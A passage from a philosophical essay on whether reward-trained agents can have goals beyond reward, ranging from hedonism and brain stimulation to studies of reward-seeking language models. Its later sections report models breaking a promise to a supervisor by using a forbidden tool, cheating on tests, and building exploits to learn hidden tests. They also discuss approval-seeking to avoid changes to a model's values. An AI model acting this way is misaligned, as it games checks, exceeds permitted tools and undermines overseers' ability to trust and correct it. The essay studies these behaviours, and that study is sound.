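Familiarity matters less in a different choice. Suppose a parent must take one of two pills. The first saves their child's life but makes the parent believe the child has died. The second lets the child die but makes the parent believe the child is happy and well. Both pills erase all memory of the choice. An agent that cared only about its future experiences would take the second pill, but many parents would surely take the first.

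### What a hedonist can reply

Psychological hedonism is the view that people's only final goal is their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Its defenders can say that we don't really accept the terms of these stories, because we keep imagining that the machine might fail even though we are told it never does.

Hedonists can also explain where our other desires come from. Matthew Silverstein (2000), who defended the view that only happiness makes a life go well, argued that we developed desires for things like real friendship because pursuing them usually makes us happy. A psychological hedonist could add that these desires are just habits that serve pleasure. But a desire can arise because it leads to pleasure and still be a desire for something other than pleasure. If it makes people turn down a lifetime of greater pleasure, it no longer serves as a means to pleasure.

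A third reply is that the parent takes the first pill because the thought of the child dying is painful *now*. This may be true, but anyone who gives this reply accepts most of what the argument needs. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent scores each future by the utility function it will have at that time, so it would take the second pill. The parent in this reply scores both futures by present feelings, which are about what happens to the child, including after the parent has forgotten the choice. If hedonism is only the claim that people choose whichever future is most pleasant to think about now, it is compatible with their having goals about the world.

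### Evidence from brain stimulation

Nobody has had to choose whether to enter an experience machine, so people may be wrong about what they would do. Direct brain stimulation is the nearest real case. In Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, one rat stimulated itself more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy (1965) gave rats access to two levers for an hour a day, one for food and one for brain stimulation, and some rats pressed the stimulation lever so much that they starved.

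Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, and then demanded it back.

These examples don't show that animals and people are reward maximizers that normally can't reach the signal. The rats received the current first, and it then reinforced whatever they had been doing. They didn't work out from a model of their own brains that the lever would be rewarding. AIXI would head for the lever before ever touching it, as soon as it predicted enough reward. If stimulation was all the woman wanted, it is also hard to explain why she asked her family to keep it from her.

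The electrical stimulation may not have given the rats much pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting from liking. Rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical that carries much of the brain's reward signal, will starve with food in front of them, but they still make the facial expressions of enjoyment when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Stimulation that acts on the dopamine system could therefore create a craving without pleasure. The stimulation experiments show that once an animal can trigger its own reward signal, doing so can dominate its behaviour, but they don't show that the signal was its goal beforehand.

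### Schroeder's theory of desire

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder offers an account of how a brain with a reward signal can want things other than reward. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he notes that desires move us to act, please us when they seem to be satisfied, and affect what we learn. Many philosophers define desire by its connection to action, but Schroeder defines it by its connection to learning. On his theory, you desire something if your brain's representation of it helps to drive a reward signal, which strengthens the habits and associations that led up to the signal.

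Suppose a father wants his daughter to pass an exam. When he learns that she has passed, his representation of this fact increases his brain's reward signal. He desires that she pass, because that is what the representation is about. The signal is part of what makes this a desire, but it isn't what he desires. He could also desire a strong signal, but only if representing the signal as strong drove his reward system. Most people don't have this desire, because they have never thought about their dopamine.

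In the theory, the father's brain produces its own reward signal from what he believes about the world, whereas AIXI's equation treats reward as an input from the environment. The father's signal then shapes what he learns.

A forged certificate would drive the father's reward system just as well as a real one. Schroeder can answer that the father would be pleased but his desire would be unsatisfied. This answer assumes that the representation is about the exam and not about certificates, so it faces the same problem as the frog and the fly. Another objection is that a being incapable of reward-based learning might still want things. If so, Schroeder hasn't explained all desire, but he could still be right about human desire.

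If the parent or the father has even one final goal of this kind, then agents shaped by reward can want things other than inputs. Such examples don't establish the whole orthogonality thesis, because human goals cover a small part of the range it requires, and no human is superintelligent.

### Turner's argument about trained networks

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument about machines in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In many kinds of reinforcement learning, the network never receives the reward as an input. The training algorithm uses it to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$, for example by the rule

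$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ after history $h$, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time.

A cleaning robot might have a single parameter, $\theta$, and put rubbish in the bin with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, otherwise leaving it on the floor. At $\theta = 0$ this probability is 0.5. If the robot uses the bin and gets a reward of 1, then with $\alpha = 1$ the rule raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62. The robot now uses the bin more often, but nothing in it represents reward, and it has no plan to get more.

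Turner concludes that reward shapes a network's thinking without necessarily becoming its aim. If a cleaning robot has never pressed its own reward button, no reward has reinforced pressing it. A more sophisticated robot might realize that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning, and avoid it for that reason, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Turner doesn't rule out that a network could come to care about reward, but he argues that we can't assume it will.

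AIXI maximizes reward by definition, and it considers even plans unlike anything it has tried. A trained network may not plan at all, and if it does, its plans could aim at something other than reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that advanced agents would take control of their reward. Their argument therefore applies to a trained network only if training has made it the kind of planner they describe.

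In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent in a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Since the coin earned the reward, the agent clearly wasn't pursuing reward. But the experiment doesn't show that it had a goal about the external world either, because we could equally well describe the agent as responding to patterns on its screen.

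### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

Language models know far more about their own training than the coin agent did. Many learn from a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether such models act on what they believe the grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing these beliefs changes its behaviour.

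The team trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour is 40 percentage points.

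The documents have to describe a conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume users shared it, and write comprehensions to please those users. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

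They then tested OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later stages sided with the grader more strongly, on average, across 14 programming evaluations. The gap changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, so the models hadn't just become more obedient to everyone.

Another test put honesty at stake. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

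| Stage of o3's training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so it was already behaving as if the grader rewarded finishing the task.

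Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained this way had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, but the researchers who trained it thought it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained against a grader comes to care about grading. The results can also be misleading if a model recognizes the test. Højmark and colleagues report a case in which a model decided to side with users because it thought the graders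 would reward that.

Some evidence also comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The exploits also suggest an interest in the grader, though a model might seek information about the tests simply to understand its task.

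### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Turner's argument leaves room for this result. If thinking about the grader leads to higher reward, training will reinforce the thinking along with the actions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, the equation says that the average level of a trait $T$ changes by

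$$\Delta \bar T = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, T)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is how successful each member of the population is.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.8, while the others earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.56 and the covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.048. If training made each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share that involved thinking about the grader would rise by $0.048/0.56$, or about 8.6 percentage points, to 28.6%. In simulations with a very small model, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* finds that traits positively correlated with reward spread and traits negatively correlated with it decline, as expected. A trait that no answer displays can't spread, however useful it would be, so a reward button that nobody has pressed may have no influence.

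The variety of training environments also matters, because a trick that works in one environment earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help in almost any environment. In *Physics of RL*, a simple mathematical model of competition between reward-seeking and such tricks, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that training covers enough different environments. The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as the tricks do. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They consider it crucial to identify the pressures that favor misaligned traits, so that developers can address the root cause.

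### Pleasing a grader and valuing a signal

AIXI receives its reward as part of its percept, but a language model usually doesn't, so these results don't show that trained models become like AIXI. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Its inputs up to that point were the same whether or not the grader existed, and it would never see the score.

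If this model's final goal was the grader's approval, the goal was about the external world, since whether the grader approved was a fact outside the model's inputs. It was a poor goal from the developers' point of view, but a goal doesn't have to be good to support the orthogonality thesis.

However, we don't know that approval was a final goal. The definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use also covers a model that pleases the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own values. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests a conjectural reason to expect models that seek approval as a final goal instead. A model with a hidden long-term goal has to keep working out that pleasing the grader serves that goal, and training might gradually remove this extra reasoning if it never affected the reward.

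It is also unclear what such a model wants. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, its author lists three questions that a reward-seeking model might ask: what the grader wants, what will change the model's weights, and what number is in a particular memory location. A model that cared about the number would overwrite it if it could, while one that cared about the grader's honest opinion would have no reason to. The experiments on programming style can't tell these models apart, because writing in the preferred style achieves all three aims. One could try to distinguish them by letting a model change its recorded score without changing the grader's judgment.

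The grader that the goal is about may not exist. Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, says that "the Grader" isn't an actual person who approves or disapproves, although models do reason about a literal grader and search for one. In ordinary use, a model may have no grader, and it might then act on a guess about what one would have liked.

### Whether only sensory goals can last

According to Arbital, Christiano worries that training may have a more basic limit. A powerful system might continually retrain its own parts and would need to check whether each part still served the system's goal. This is fairly easy if the goal is a direct function of sense data, such as a high reading on a sensor. If the goal is to make diamonds, the system must judge the state of the world at every check, and a part under training might learn to exploit mistakes in that judgment. Perhaps only sensory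 goals would then remain stable.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano describes this more cautiously as a possible inefficiency. Some useful algorithms may work by optimizing sensory data, and a system might have to use a fixed share of its resources to redirect them towards anything else. He also suggests that systems with complicated goals may have to do slightly more work than systems with simple ones.

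Yudkowsky answers in his article that this would be bad news for alignment if it were true. Human welfare is also a goal about the world, so a limit that ruled out paperclip maximizers on these grounds would also rule out machines that cared about people. In the discussion, he proposes counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be about 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, under which the gap must shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated, but he agrees that losing 5% would be regrettable but not catastrophic. He estimates that if two projects were racing and their productivity typically varied by a factor of two, the one with the 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time.

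The worry doesn't affect agents with unlimited computing power, which Christiano thinks are probably orthogonal. Humans are some evidence against the strongest version of the worry, because we have limited brains and still seem to care about things we will never perceive. But we don't redesign our own brains, so we give little evidence about whether such goals would survive repeated retraining. The late stages of o3's training fit the worry in one respect, since training rewarded whatever the grader could check and the model increasingly followed the grader, but the grader's verdict was not part of the model's sense data.
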